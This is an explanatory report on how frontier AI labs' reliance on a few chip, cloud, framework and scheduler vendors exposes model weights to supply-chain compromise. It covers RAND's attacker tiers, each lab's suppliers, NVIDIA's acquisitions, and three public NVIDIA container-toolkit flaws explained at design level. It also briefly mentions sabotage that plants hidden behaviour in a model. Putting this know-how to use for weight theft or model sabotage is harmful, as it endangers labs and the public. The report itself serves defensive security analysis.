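# Concentration of frontier AI dependencies on a few chip, cloud and framework vendors

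## How a compromised supplier can reach a frontier lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They compete with one another but rely on many of the same suppliers. NVIDIA sells chips to most of them, a handful of cloud companies rent them computing capacity, and much of their software is built on free components such as PyTorch. A product, service or piece of code that several labs rely on is called a shared dependency. Some of these are hard to replace. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) cites earlier work by Gambacorta and Shreeti, which found that NVIDIA has so few rivals because much other AI software depends on CUDA, the company's platform for running general computations on its chips.

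A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier or component they already trust. Its reach is the number of organisations, and systems within them, that the compromised supplier could affect. For frontier labs, the questions are whether an attacker who compromised one supplier could reach every lab at once, and which suppliers matter most, given what an attacker could do from inside each.

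### The layers under a training run

A training run is a program that runs across thousands of chips, often for weeks or months. It produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to RAND (2024), the American research organisation, the weights of frontier models take up terabytes of storage. Sheh and Geappen divide the inputs to an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure. The layers described here belong to the last two.

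The chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the lowest layer and does the arithmetic. Its firmware, a small program stored on the device, starts the chip and manages its memory and power. The model's weights must be in the chip's memory in usable form while the chip works on them, so malicious firmware could in principle copy or alter them without the operating system detecting it.

The driver passes work from ordinary programs to the GPU. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code can read or change everything else on the machine. RAND observed in 2024 that high-severity flaws in GPU drivers were still being found at a high rate. CUDA's libraries load into the training program and can read whatever that program can.

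Engineers commonly wrap a training program and its libraries in a container, an isolated package whose software can normally access only its own files and processes. The software that sets up the isolation has far broader permissions than the software inside it. NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gives containers access to the machine's GPUs, does part of this setup, so a failure in the toolkit can expose the whole machine to a program inside a container. GitHub, the code-hosting service, warns of a similar risk in automated builds, where a job that can reach the Docker socket, the control channel of a common container system, can inspect the other containers running there and run commands in them.

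Labs also rent machines from cloud providers. A provider's control plane is the set of systems that create, configure and grant access to customers' machines, and it runs outside those machines. An intruder in the control plane could copy a disk, give a new account access to stored weights or delete the cluster, even if the machines' drivers had no flaws. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds reduces the risk, but the weights must be decrypted somewhere before anyone can use them.

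A framework such as PyTorch turns a researcher's description of a model into operations on the chips, and loads and saves the weights. Because it runs inside the training program, it can read the weights, the training data and the model's design, and change the arithmetic.

The job scheduler decides which machines run which program, starts the program on each machine and restarts it after a crash. Even if it never opens the file that holds the weights, it can start other programs across the cluster, often with access to the same storage as the training job.

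Developer tools, the dependency farthest from the chips, include editors, code repositories and CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) services, which automatically build, test and release software. These tools can read and change source code, and the build services usually hold passwords and keys as well. GitHub warns that one compromised "action", a reusable step in its build service, would have access to every secret configured on the repository and might be able to write to the repository. Even a build service that doesn't use GPUs may therefore hold the key to the storage containing the model weights.

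### How an update establishes trust

Suppliers publish fixes and new features for all of these layers, and each update gives new code the same authority as the old code. The lab's security then depends on how its systems check that an update is genuine.

Much software comes as a package, a bundle of files with a name and version number, which an installer fetches from a registry such as PyPI, the main public one for Python. Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on. RAND notes that third-party code makes up a very significant portion of most organisations' code, often the majority. If the installer is set to fetch the newest version, whoever controls the package's registry account decides what code the lab will run.

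Developers mark a version of their code with a tag, a readable label such as "v3" that points to one snapshot of the code. The owner, or an intruder with the owner's access, can move the tag to a different snapshot. In March 2025, attackers pushed malicious code to an existing tag of a popular GitHub action, tj-actions/changed-files. According to *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026), an engineering guideline from the web agency Lullabot, every project that referenced the action by that tag automatically ran the new code.

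A commit hash identifies one fixed snapshot of code. It is computed from the snapshot and its history, so changing the code produces a different hash. To pass off other code under the same hash, an attacker would need a collision, which is two different snapshots with the same hash. Engineers commonly use commit hashes for pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact, verified version.

Pinning to a hash prevents attacks that rely on moved tags, as Lullabot claims, but it does not help if the pinned snapshot was malicious from the start or if the pinned code downloads something that nobody pinned. GitHub also tells developers to check that the hash comes from the action's own repository and not from a copy of it. Lullabot recommends Renovate, a tool that updates the hash whenever the tag moves, "without manual effort". If nobody reads the proposed change before accepting it, the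 pin follows the tag, even to malicious code. Leaving pins unchanged is also risky, because GitHub's Dependabot service issues no alerts about vulnerable actions pinned by hash, so a lab that pins has to track known flaws some other way.

Tags can usually be moved, but GitHub (2025) announced an exception called immutable releases. Once a publisher marks a release as immutable, nobody can change or delete its tag or files. Such a release can still be malicious when it is first published.

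A hash identifies code but doesn't show who published it, so publishers also use digital signatures. The publisher computes a signature from the release with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the release is safe. If an attacker gets into the publisher's build system and adds malicious code before the signing step, the publisher will sign that code too. An attacker who steals the private key can sign any code. The underlying mathematics can also fail. RAND describes a group that exploited a weak hash function in 2012 to create a bogus certificate authority, a body that vouches for who owns which key, and used it to spread the Flame malware.

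### Outages, flaws and malicious releases

A vendor's outage, a flaw in a vendor's product and malicious code in a vendor's release differ in what an attacker gains. People often confuse them because each can hit many customers in the same week.

An outage stops the supplier's service. Customers lose time and money, and perhaps any training progress since the last save, but the outage alone doesn't give outsiders access to their systems.

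A flaw is a defect that the supplier shipped unintentionally. An attacker must be able to reach the vulnerable component before exploiting it. One example is LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that became public in January 2024. According to RAND, a malicious process could use it to extract private GPU memory, which might include model weights, but only if the process was already running on the local system.

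A malicious release gives an attacker that foothold. The attacker breaks into the supplier, alters the code before publication and waits for customers to install it. Because customers install the altered code themselves, it gets past their defences. It then runs with the privileges of the component that contains it, which for a driver are kernel privileges. The attackers still have to find what they are looking for and, if they want a copy, get the data out.

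*Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts an incident as a supply-chain attack only if it involves attacks on both a supplier and a customer. This excludes the campaign against users of IT monitoring software made by Centreon. Attackers, reportedly the group Sandworm, spent three years breaking in through outdated installations exposed to the internet, but nobody had compromised Centreon itself and the flaws were accidental. ENISA also excludes malicious packages that imitate the names of well-known ones, because the attackers tampered with neither an existing package nor the registry. RAND is less strict and lists Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging component, among its supply-chain examples. Counts of "supply-chain attacks" from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

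ENISA confirmed 24 attacks that met its strict definition between January 2020 and early July 2021. The attackers targeted the supplier's code in 66% of them and its data in 20%. An intruder who finds customers' passwords in a build service, for example, can log in with them even if the supplier publishes nothing malicious. ENISA also found that in 66% of the attacks, the supplier did not know, or was not open about, how the attackers got in. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and now five years old, but the last one suggests that customers may struggle to judge a supplier by its own account of a breach.

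The distinction between a flaw and a malicious release matters most to a lab's security team on the day an update appears, when the team cannot tell from the new version number whether the update is a fix or an attack. The team should install the fix for a serious flaw quickly, because attackers read the announcement too, but if the release is malicious it is safer to wait, ideally long enough for somebody else to discover the problem first.

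### What the attacker may want

An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND's report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early systems by now. It also cites an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. But moving terabytes of weights takes time, and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them.

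Research secrets are smaller and more scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, describes them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A stolen technique is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped thief can use it in every later model. Some techniques fit into a few lines of code, so an attacker may need only a compromised editor or repository to steal one, without any access to the cluster.

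Sabotage means changing a lab's work, for example by corrupting a training run or planting a hidden behaviour in a model. The attacker must be able to make changes but, at least in simple cases, does not need a way to send data out. Cutting a cluster off from the internet makes theft much harder, but does less against code that came in with an approved update and needs no further instructions. Disruption is cruder, since an attacker who can delete machines or block access to them can stop the work without understanding it.

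Published research on this subject focuses more on theft and secrecy than on sabotage. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights and excludes the integrity and availability of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider integrity and availability only where they affect secrecy. A supplier could therefore rank low in either framework and still give an attacker a highly effective way to sabotage a training run.

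### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get at the weights) in nine categories, based on the literature and interviews with 32 experts. The supply-chain category covers the services and equipment a lab uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and vendors with access to its information. The report lists deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain separately, among the attacks specific to AI.

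The report also defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Capacity | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most |
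| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

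The capacities describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. By RAND's definitions, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. The wording for SL5 is also noticeably weaker than for the lower levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. No frontier lab makes all the software and hardware it runs on, and the SL5 benchmark suggests that a lab either develop these itself or obtain them from "an extremely reliable source".

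## Which suppliers each frontier lab depends on

Frontier labs share only some of their vendors. NVIDIA supplies chips to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but Google trains its Gemini models on processors it designs, and Anthropic divides its work among three families of chips. The labs also differ in their clouds, frameworks and schedulers. They have more in common beneath those layers, because one company manufactures most of their chips, a few companies make the memory, and the servers generally run Linux.

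Public evidence of which suppliers each lab uses is uneven. Companies announce large chip and cloud contracts, often years before the hardware arrives, but rarely explain which machines trained which model. Many contracts cover inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A supplier of inference chips handles the model weights but may have no part in training. The broadest public record comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract reported relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents. Its records usefully supplement the companies' own statements, though many rest on a single news story.

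### OpenAI's widening list

From 2019 to 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, under a contract that required all training and inference to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, this requirement constrained OpenAI as demand grew. OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, it had "run out of GPUs". Several months later the two companies renegotiated their contract, which left OpenAI free to buy cloud capacity from any provider. Besides its long-term commitment to Microsoft, OpenAI has major cloud deals with Amazon's AWS, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google Cloud.

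OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* credits Microsoft's computing capacity and NVIDIA's chips as foundational to the company's growth. It also names AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank. Among these, AMD and Cerebras sell chips, while Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing capacity.

OpenAI's chip deals with suppliers other than NVIDIA total nearly 17 gigawatts, measured by the electrical power the chips will draw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* reports 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, 750 megawatts from Cerebras and 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI will design with Broadcom. But the Broadcom figure came from a term sheet, a preliminary agreement, and the AMD deliveries were to begin only in the second half of 2026.

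In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, the first chip from their partnership, which is for inference. In August, OpenAI claimed that it processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much per kilowatt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that OpenAI measured this itself, that NVIDIA's GB300 still does more work per chip package, and that volume production will not ramp up until 2027.

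The available evidence suggests that OpenAI still relies mainly on NVIDIA for training. *AWS secures a strategic advantage*, by the technology consultancy ABI Research, reports that OpenAI committed to 2 gigawatts of training capacity on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, alongside 3 gigawatts for inference. This single report isn't enough to establish how OpenAI divides its training among suppliers, and AMD's GPUs can also train models. But so far, OpenAI's newer suppliers seem to have reduced its reliance on NVIDIA more for inference than for training.

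OpenAI's suppliers also include a direct competitor, Google, whose AI chips it began renting in 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI now plans to buy the chips outright. Neither company has given details.

### The other labs

Google DeepMind is the clearest exception to the labs' dependence on NVIDIA. The 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the training hardware as Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's processors for machine learning. It lists the software as JAX, Google's framework for expressing a model as operations on TPUs or GPUs, and Pathways, Google's system for coordinating work across many chips. Google also owns the data centres. A malicious NVIDIA driver would have no direct path into a training run of this kind, but NVIDIA's software is present elsewhere in Google's operations because Google Cloud rents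 NVIDIA GPUs to customers.

Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. It planned to expand to as many as one million TPUs, while Amazon remained its main training partner and cloud provider. Anthropic also has financial ties to Amazon and Google. Cen and colleagues record Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion, and they find reports of Google supplying Anthropic in 34 separate months and investing in it in 40. Using three kinds of chip limits how much of Anthropic's computing an NVIDIA compromise could affect, but Anthropic has to trust the separate firmware and drivers for each kind.

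Meta relies heavily on NVIDIA. The two companies are among the most persistent pairs in Cen and colleagues' data, and the recurring link is supply, not investment. Meta also designs its own chips, called MTIA, which it first used to rank and recommend content, but this does not show that it can train a frontier model without NVIDIA. Meta owns large data centres but also has a reported $10 billion cloud contract with Google.

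NVIDIA is the only supplier that appears in the records for xAI. In December 2024, xAI's Colossus training system ran on 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and NVIDIA later invested in xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so xAI's computing now belongs to a larger group with its own infrastructure and suppliers.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao models, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion yuan in 2025. The plan depended on whether NVIDIA could sell its H200 chips in China. A government can therefore cut a Chinese lab off from a supplier the lab would prefer to keep, which gives the lab a reason unrelated to security to develop alternatives.

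The labs also use different software. OpenAI said in 2020 that it had standardised on PyTorch, the framework that began at Meta. xAI said in 2023 that it had built its training software on JAX, the programming language Rust, and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. Either company may have changed its practice since then. A Reuters report by Cherney and Nellis in April 2026 found that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral used Slurm, an open-source job scheduler, for some tasks, including elements of training. None of the three responded to Reuters' request for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company used another method, based on technology from Google. That description fits Kubernetes, which Google created, but the spokesperson did not name it.

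The table shows each lab's suppliers as of early December 2026, with the year of the evidence where known. "Not established" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean the company keeps the detail secret.

| Lab | Training chips | Clouds and data-centre operators | Framework | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA GPUs (ABI Research); share of training on other chips not established | Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave (OpenAI); Google Cloud (Built In) | PyTorch (company, 2020) | Method based on Google technology (company spokesperson, 2026) |
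| Anthropic | Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs (company, 2025) | AWS and Google Cloud (company, 2025) | Not established | Slurm for some tasks (Cherney and Nellis, 2026); no comment from Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs (company, 2025) | Google | JAX and Pathways (company, 2025) | Not established |
| Meta | NVIDIA GPUs (Cen and colleagues, 2026); role of MTIA in frontier training not established | Its own; Google Cloud (press report, 2026) | PyTorch, which Meta created | Slurm for some tasks (Cherney and Nellis, 2026); no comment from Meta |
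| xAI | NVIDIA GPUs (press report, 2024) | Its own Colossus site; part of SpaceX since 2026 | JAX (company, 2023) | Kubernetes (company, 2023) |
| ByteDance | NVIDIA chips, subject to export rules (press report, 2025); share used for training not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

NVIDIA is the most widely shared supplier in the table, appearing in five of the six rows. Google is the only exception, but a substantial one because it is one of the leading labs. No framework or scheduler appears in every row, and labs that use the same one may run different versions with their own changes.

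### Suppliers beneath the alternatives

A lab that replaces NVIDIA's chips with another company's usually still depends on the same manufacturer. Sheh and Geappen cite work by Gambacorta and Shreeti on NVIDIA's reliance on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a single producer exposed to geopolitical risk. TSMC also makes AMD's AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic therefore depends on TSMC for all three of its chip families, even though each has a different designer.

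AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's supply. OpenAI's Jalapeño has six stacks of HBM4, with a capacity of 216 gibibytes, and NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of the older HBM3E, so a lab that designs its own processor still competes with NVIDIA for memory.

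An AI accelerator needs a host, a conventional processor that runs the operating system and hands the accelerator its work. OpenAI deploys its own accelerator, Jalapeño, with AMD's EPYC processors as hosts. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, describes the choice as a pragmatic way to reduce risk and design the system quickly, and considers NVIDIA's new standalone processor less mature. Jalapeño replaces one NVIDIA component, but OpenAI still depends on an outside supplier for the host, which is a sensitive component because its firmware runs before the operating system starts.

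Those hosts generally run Linux, whichever accelerator they control. Linux is open source, so each lab can inspect it, remove parts it doesn't need and build its own version. But two labs with different chips, clouds and frameworks can still have the same kernel flaw.

TSMC may be harder to replace than Linux, but Linux gives an attacker a more direct route into an existing cluster. If TSMC's factories stopped, labs would struggle to get new chips, though their existing clusters would keep running. An attacker working through the factories would have to alter hardware before delivery and would find it hard to change afterwards. Linux receives new code constantly, and some of it reaches clusters already in use.

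### What a count of relationships can measure

Cen and colleagues tried to measure this concentration across the industry. They began with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. They then ran a language model on each page twice to record who was connected to whom, how, and in which direction. The data contain about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that appeared in fewer than three records and applied other filters.

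Their main measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists normally apply to market shares. It is the sum of the squares of those shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. If four companies each have a quarter of the market, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the index rises to 0.52 if one company has 70% and the other three have 10% each, and to 1 if one company has the whole market.

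Cen and colleagues calculate the HHI from each company's share of reported relationships instead of its market share. They count repeated reports of the same type of relationship between the same two companies once a month. The index covers only established ties between companies, so it includes fewer organisations than the full network of 4,520. The last column of the table gives 1 divided by the HHI, which is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index.

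| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Relationships held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.020 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| AI data | 559 | 0.026 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Compute and hardware has the highest HHI of any part of the network measured, though the HHI tends to be higher in groups with fewer members. If the 740 companies in this layer had equal shares, their HHI would be about 0.0014. The actual figure is about 40 times that, whereas the HHI for the whole network is about 72 times its own equal-share level. But compute and hardware also leads on the share held by the top 10% and on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, with 0.881 against 0.835 for the whole network. The conclusion that this layer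 is unusually concentrated therefore does not depend on the HHI alone.

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their evidence for this is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% have broadly increased since late 2023, but so has 1/HHI, which rises when relationships are spread over more companies.

Cen and colleagues looked for organisations that connect otherwise separate parts of the industry. They used an algorithm to group organisations that share many neighbours into communities, then counted each organisation's links to neighbours in other communities. In compute and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 of these links, AMD 48, Microsoft and Google 46 each, and TSMC 27. They argue that the network is sensitive to the failure of organisations with many such links.

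The gap in link counts between NVIDIA and AMD probably overstates the difference between them. The researchers searched for 36 companies by name, including NVIDIA but not AMD or TSMC, so AMD and TSMC entered the data only when a page about another company mentioned them. Link counts are also a poor measure of importance. TSMC has 27 links, but it makes the chips for several companies that rank above it, and a customer that cannot switch to another manufacturer still counts as one link.

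The figures also don't measure market share, because a contract worth billions of dollars and a small pilot project can each count as one relationship. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), NVIDIA holds more than half of the market for data-centre GPUs. A company with half of a market contributes 0.25 to the HHI by itself, almost five times the 0.054 that Cen and colleagues calculated from relationships. They acknowledge that an index based on revenue would probably be higher.

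Counts of reported supplier relationships do not directly measure software exposure. A lab can install PyTorch or Linux without a contract or press release, so news reports may never mention the dependency. A reported investment or partnership may also involve no shared code. Even a record that NVIDIA supplies a lab does not show how many of the lab's machines run NVIDIA's driver, which version they run or whether they hold model weights.

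The individual records appear fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 at random, 45 matched their source on every point tested, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked, in some cases because the page had disappeared. But a record that matches its source can still be wrong if the news report is wrong. In February 2026, one outlet described a plan for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another on the same day put the expected investment at about $20 billion. The data are most useful for finding out that a tie exists. A security team would then need the lab's own inventory to judge what a compromise could reach.

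### NVIDIA's purchases in other layers

Products listed separately can also have the same owner. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced that it had acquired SchedMD, the leading developer of Slurm. Senator Elizabeth Warren confirmed in an April 2026 letter that the deal was complete (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, by NVIDIA's count. Some AI labs now use it to assign training jobs to machines, and NVIDIA's drivers already run with high privileges on those machines.

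NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. The engineers and executives who spoke to Cherney and Nellis worried mainly that NVIDIA would favour its own chips, for instance by supporting them in Slurm sooner than AMD's. Some pointed to Bright Computing, a maker of cluster-management software that NVIDIA bought in 2022. They said its software now ran worse on other companies' chips unless customers did extra work. NVIDIA denied this. Other Slurm users were not immediately concerned, and some hoped NVIDIA's money would pay for overdue improvements.

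In her letter to the US secretaries of energy and defence, Warren raises a similar concern about competition, but she also treats the purchase as a security problem because a single provider creates a chokepoint that foreign actors could exploit. She asked both departments which of their supercomputers relied on Slurm, and wrote that no public information showed how far their systems depended on NVIDIA. She overstates the case by calling Slurm one of NVIDIA's proprietary products, since the code remains open source. Her point about support is stronger, because Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, had planned to buy Slurm maintenance for a new supercomputer directly from SchedMD, and NVIDIA now controls that expertise.

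If SchedMD's developers now share accounts, build systems or signing keys with the rest of NVIDIA, one intrusion at NVIDIA might let an attacker alter both the driver and the Slurm scheduler, even if a lab's inventory lists them as separate products. The acquisition alone does not show that they share any of these. A lab could reduce the risk by maintaining its own copy of Slurm, but it would have to take on much of the work that SchedMD does now.

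NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download AI models, for about $12.9 billion. The site hosts over three million models, along with datasets and tools, according to The Indian Express. As of 4 December, NVIDIA still expected the deal to close in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers will not need NVIDIA's hardware to use the site.

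US competition officials are examining both deals. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Department of Justice had asked whether the Hugging Face purchase would give NVIDIA control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI". The report, published by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, says the department has also looked at SchedMD and may take no action. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* lists two more transactions under scrutiny: the purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and a 2025 agreement to license technology from the chip company Groq and hire its engineers.

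These officials are asking whether NVIDIA could disadvantage its rivals, and nothing in the reports suggests that the acquired software has become less secure. The deals do change which dependencies a lab should group together. NVIDIA already owns the companies behind Slurm, Bright Computing's cluster manager and Run:ai, so a lab that uses them with NVIDIA's chips depends on one company at several layers. Hugging Face remains a separate company until its sale closes, and a break-in at NVIDIA would not by itself give an attacker control of what Hugging Face distributes.

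## NVIDIA's drivers, CUDA and container toolkit

A lab that trains on NVIDIA's chips also runs NVIDIA's software on every machine that holds them. Several parts of that software are privileged, meaning they can read or change everything else on the machine. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so that training is not directly exposed to NVIDIA's software. At the other leading labs, an intruder could exploit an accidental flaw in the software or try to break into NVIDIA and alter the software there.

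### A GPU job from start to finish

When a machine starts, the Linux kernel loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver then loads firmware onto the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that manages the rest of the chip. Some firmware is stored permanently on the GPU, but the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so a driver update usually includes new GSP firmware.

Next, the job scheduler starts a container on the machine. A container cannot normally use the GPU, so the container toolkit has to provide access. The cloud security company Wiz explains how this works with Docker containers. The toolkit adds a hook, an extra step, to the container's start-up. The hook gives the container access to the driver's libraries and to the GPU's device files, which programs use to send requests to the driver. It runs on the host machine, outside the container, before some of the container's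 security restrictions take effect. The training program starts only after the hook has finished.

The program then loads CUDA's libraries. Some do standard arithmetic, such as multiplying matrices, and others move data between GPUs. The program calls the driver through the device files to get GPU memory and a channel for sending work to the chip. CUDA can then send most work directly to the chip, without going through the kernel. The driver handles errors and changes in memory use, and frees the GPU's memory when the job ends.

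A container with a GPU can always send requests to the driver, even though it cannot see the host's files or other programs. If the driver mishandles one of those requests, a program inside the container may be able to take over the kernel.

| Component | Where it runs | What malicious code there could do | Can customers rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | In the host's kernel | Read or change anything on the machine | Yes, for recent GPUs; NVIDIA has published the source code since 2022 |
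| GSP firmware | On the GPU | Read or alter the GPU's work, and reach the host's memory unless the host restricts it | No; it is closed, and the chip accepts only versions that NVIDIA has signed |
| CUDA libraries | Inside the training program | Read the weights and data, and change the arithmetic | Mostly not; a few are open source, such as NCCL, which moves data between GPUs |
| Container toolkit | On the host, with administrator rights, while a container starts | Take control of the host | Yes; it is open source |

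A lab can read and compile the driver's source code, but the driver still needs closed firmware that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP). By the time NVIDIA opened the driver, much of the work that older drivers did in the kernel had already moved to the GSP. CUDA's core library and main mathematical libraries are also closed, and a lab would struggle to replace them without losing speed.

The container toolkit is easier to inspect because NVIDIA publishes its source code, and Google hosts a copy. Wiz found its first toolkit flaw by reading that code, but only after the flawed versions were in wide use.

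### Three flaws in the container toolkit

Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed three serious flaws in its container toolkit. Each could let a malicious container image (the packaged file from which a container starts) take control of the host machine.

Wiz reported the first, CVE-2024-0132, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. It was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The toolkit looked up certain library files in the image, recorded their locations inside the container, and later used those locations to attach the files. In the meantime, an image could change what was at a location so that the toolkit attached the host's own files instead. A safer design checks the file at the moment of use, or keeps hold of the exact file it checked.

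Wiz found several cloud providers where it could exploit the flaw, and in some cases it could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google product that isolates containers more strictly than Docker. Amazon's cloud confirmed that the flaw affected its Kubernetes service and Bottlerocket operating system, and issued patched versions, according to Wiz (2024).

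NVIDIA's security team then discovered that the first fix was incomplete. MITRE (2025), which maintains the CVE catalogue, published a record of the remaining problem, CVE-2025-23359, on 12 February 2025, four and a half months after the first fix. Customers who had promptly installed that fix were still vulnerable during those months.

This time NVIDIA switched off the feature that contained the flaw. The feature let a container supply its own CUDA compatibility libraries, which allow a program built for a newer version of CUDA to run on a machine with an older driver. Customers could turn it back on, but NVIDIA warned that they would lose the protection. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* shows that Amazon updated one of its ready-made machine images on 17 February and told users who needed the libraries to configure the library location themselves.

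NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that the feature soon returned, in version 1.17.5, through a new hook. That hook was vulnerable to the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Wiz explains in *NVIDIAScape* that the hook ran with high privileges on the host but inherited environment variables from the container image. These variables are named settings that affect how a program runs and can determine which code it loads. A malicious image could therefore make the host run the attacker's code with the hook's privileges. A privileged program should start with its own settings and ignore any from software it does not trust.

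| Flaw | Design error | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Files could change between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same error, after an incomplete fix | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged hook accepted settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 9.0 |

The first two flaws did not affect machines that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to containers. But according to MITRE (2025), before version 1.17.5 the third flaw affected only machines that did. A team that had switched to CDI to avoid the first two flaws would have exposed itself to the third. Restoring the compatibility feature in 1.17.5 seems to have extended the third flaw to machines without CDI.

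The fix for the third flaw was also easy to overlook. Version 1.17.7 caused failures in some systems, including some that ran containers under Slurm, and NVIDIA advised affected customers to pin the toolkit to 1.17.6 until the next release. Both versions had the flaw. The next release, 1.17.8, fixed it, but NVIDIA described 1.17.8 as a bugfix release and did not mention the flaw in the release notes. A lab that had pinned 1.17.6 and relied on those notes might have seen no urgent reason to upgrade before NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July.

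Advisories also differed on the fixed version of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's tool for installing the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. The Hacker News listed 25.3.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) listed 25.3.2. The later version was the safer choice, but an automated scanner's results would depend on which advisory it used.

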